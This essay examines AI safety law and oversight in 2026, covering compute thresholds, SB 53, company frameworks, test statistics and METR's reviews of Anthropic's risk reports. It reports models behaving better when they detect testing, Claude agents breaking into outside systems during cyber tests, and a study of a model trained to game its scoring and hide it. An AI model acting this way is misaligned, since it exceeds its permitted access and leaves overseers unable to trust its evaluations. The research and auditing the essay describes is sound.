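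OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It initially set no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

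Companies' record on an earlier set of White House commitments gives some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared 16 companies' public statements with promises they had made from 2023 onwards. The average company scored about half of the available points, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so those that scored zero may have had security measures they kept secret.

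The federal government also offers to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary under the June 2026 executive order that created the scheme. In September a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind the scheme, arguing that the process should not be confidential (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a model has to meet any standard.

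### Which models and which catastrophes

Legislators needed a way to identify dangerous models before anyone had tested them, so they set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

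A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 · parameters · tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 · (4.05 × 10^11) · (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of the American one.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when no safety test is possible. But the result is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. A developer could also stop just short of the threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the Soviet Union similarly avoided a 1967 treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" by developing missiles that flew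 along an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. The European Commission can classify a model below its threshold as having systemic risk, but American legislators would have to amend their statutes to cover one.

In January 2026 Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026), in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, compared the penalties and reporting deadlines, which appear here with the thresholds and starting dates:

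| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Applies from | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher | $1 million | $1 million to $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's control, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt and colleagues find that last wording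 in New York's act too. As originally passed, the New York act required 100 casualties instead of 50, but later amendments brought it closer to California's.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

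Miller and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested how these penalties would work in practice. A month later, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own document, which OpenAI was best placed to know.

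### Writing the rule you have to follow

Suppose a company's framework says it won't release a model if novices who use it succeed in more than 20 percent of attempts at a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons. The company tests a new model, and 26 percent of attempts succeed. It can hold the model back or add safeguards until the figure falls to 20 percent. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks SB 53 and risks a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company this duty covers. It can also raise the limit to 30 percent before the release. California then requires it to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

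That last option isn't necessarily dishonest. The 20 percent limit may have been a guess, and later research may have shown that the laboratory task was a poor proxy for making a weapon. But someone who reads only the final report will learn only that the model passed.

The EU is harder to satisfy this way. The AI Office can question a developer's limit, and the Commission can order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. A company with a turnover of €10 billion also risks a fine of up to €300 million.

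In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this unilateral commitment and limited delays to narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic had a significant lead over competitors.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange about this between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected to the change and to a second document, Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework". He considered the framework weaker than the scaling policy, and it contained no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

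The company wrote the second document to comply with laws such as SB 53. Developers who separate their legal promises from their other policies can drop the other policies without breaking the law. Making frameworks enforceable can therefore backfire by giving companies a reason to promise less.

Amodei's defence still has some force. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, the pause may only send customers to less careful developers. A promise from 2023 may also commit a company to safeguards that turned out to be useless. But these are reasons for someone outside the company to decide when the promise should change.

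In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk was tolerable or specified which abilities would make the company pause development. The scores measure documents, and a company might be more careful in practice than on paper, but under SB 53 the state can enforce the document.

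### A thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 1,000 ordinary office tasks and it never deletes a file without permission. The developer might report a failure rate of zero. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

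(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The agent could therefore fail up to 0.3 percent of the time. If people use it a million times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day.

The clean record rules out an agent that fails often. An agent that failed 1 percent of the time would get through 1,000 trials without a failure only about four times in 100,000. The record is much weaker evidence against rare failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass this test 90 percent of the time and then delete files for about 100 users a day. The developer would need three million clean trials to show, with the same confidence, that the agent would average no more than one failure a day. Ruling out rarer failures would take even more trials, which is a problem for laws about catastrophes, because a single failure may cause one.

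The calculation also assumes that the developer ran the test only once. If the developer tests ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets a clean record. A report that mentions only that version would be accurate but misleading. To interpret a clean record, an auditor therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

Real users also differ from testers. Office workers may ask for things that the developer didn't think to test, and an attacker will keep changing a request until it works. A failure rate measured on typical requests is therefore weak evidence about the worst failure that somebody can find.

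A single run of a test can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97 of 100 safety questions correctly in one run. It may always get the other three wrong, or it may have a 97 percent chance of getting each question right.

In the first case, asking each question five times would make no difference. In the second, the model would get about 86 of the 100 questions right all five times, because 0.97^5 is about 0.86. The two cases would look the same on a test that asks each question once.

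Models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave better when they do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, considers this possibility a weakness in the evidence from alignment tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. The 186-page report covers its models up to 15 July, including one it used only internally. One section deals with misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend.

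Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section structured much like a safety case. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have kept hidden, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations. For misbehaviour that occurs only in particular situations, the argument relies partly on monitoring, which Anthropic expects to catch most harm before it becomes catastrophic. The section also includes a review by Claude, the model family being assessed.

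Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the findings, points out that the previous rating was "very low". SB 53 does not specify what a developer must do when such a rating gets worse.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by three METR researchers, who called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The researchers made small changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions.

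Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had included only in the internal version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

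Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the models are safe because they can't do much harm, the argument that they are safe gets weaker as models become more capable. A developer could then repeat the same tests, write them up just as carefully and get the same results for a model that is much more dangerous.

METR found a similar gap in the part of Anthropic's reports on whether AI could automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report didn't give enough evidence to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public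 sign that the model had automated a key field.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since the February report, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check whether the models changed, the threshold changed, or both.

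### What outside review depends on

METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had documented its work. Anthropic's description of its survey let METR find the miscounted answer, and its written records let METR compare two sets of evidence on monitoring. A developer that releases a model with a one-page summary gives reviewers much less to criticise, so the most criticised report may come from one of the more open companies.

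Writing things down also helps a company find its own mistakes. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of relevant records. Staff came across those records, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

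Anthropic also admitted in the August risk report that it went eleven months without noticing a gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an episode in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A company that never had to account for its safeguards might not have looked for these problems, or might have kept quiet about them.

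This is good evidence that documentation helps, but weaker evidence that the laws do. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own policy, and they contain far more detail than the summary SB 53 requires. Anthropic also chose to work with METR. Another company could comply with the same law and produce nothing an outsider could usefully check.

Even a company willing to be evaluated controls what the public sees. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it has no veto over what they publish about risk, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Yet three weeks later, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the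 details could help other developers speed up their work. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers to trust METR's conclusions rather than check them.

The auditors that the White House signatories have promised to hire face a more basic problem, which is that they have no equivalent of the shared accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could easily verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised,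 but they can't yet determine whether passing them means that the model is safe.

Documentation may help solve this problem too. Researchers can't develop a standard for evidence they never see, and when two companies publish their methods, others can try to work out which is better. Written records may also help people who suffer harm. Miller and colleagues expect risk assessments and incident reports to provide evidence in negligence cases, although none of the three laws gives victims a new right to sue.

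### Harms that don't count as catastrophes

A company that tests only for the listed catastrophes can miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. Suppose criminals use a model to imitate people's relatives on the phone and cheat 20 million victims out of $100 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but it comes from 20 million incidents rather than one.

A single death can also fall below a legal threshold for harm. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The EU's definition of a serious incident can cover one death if the model led to it. California's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the state counts a smaller number only in special cases, such as an injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of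 it.

Claude's break-ins during testing may not count in California either. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the break-ins injured nobody, and the models believed, or at least had been told, that the systems weren't real. They were still a warning about what a more capable agent could do with the same configuration error.

Some changes can happen without an incident. People may come to depend on a chatbot for company, or a few firms may gain a great deal of power because their models do most of the world's research. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. A regulator could not detect such a speed-up from the events of a single day.

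Legislators had reasons to keep the list short. The worst outcomes deserve the most attention, and a team that has to check for every possible harm may examine none of them properly. Other laws can deal with the harms left off the list. Since January 2026, for example, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A short list does harm only if the developer, or a customer reading its report, takes "no catastrophic risk" to mean "safe".

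### Planted faults and changed decisions

To find out whether documentation prevents catastrophes, researchers need to measure something they can observe sooner than the catastrophes themselves. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent a year, the average wait for one would be 50 years, and showing that a rule had halved that chance would take far longer.

One way to test evaluations is to plant faults in models and see whether evaluators find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

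A regulator could do this on a larger scale, using the evaluations that developers already submit. Suppose it prepares 40 models and plants a serious fault in 20 of them. If the evaluators catch 18 of the 20 faults and wrongly flag one sound model, a clean report would lower an estimated 10 percent chance of such a fault to about 1 percent. If they catch only eight, a clean report would lower it only to about 7 percent, which is little reassurance. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a bad score would be stronger evidence against the evaluations than a good score would be for them.

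Regulators could also ask developers to predict how often a particular failure, such as an agent deleting files without permission, will occur in ordinary use. After the release, independent researchers would check the prediction against a random sample of real sessions, with users' details removed. Predictions that are usually right would show that a developer's tests measure how its models behave in use, but a developer whose models fail ten times as often as predicted needs better tests, even if its paperwork is complete.

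Finally, a test can't make a model safer unless somebody acts on the result. Before testing, developers could give a regulator their planned release date and safeguards, then explain any changes afterwards. If a company's plans never change, either its models are unusually safe or its tests aren't influencing its decisions, and the planted faults would help show which.
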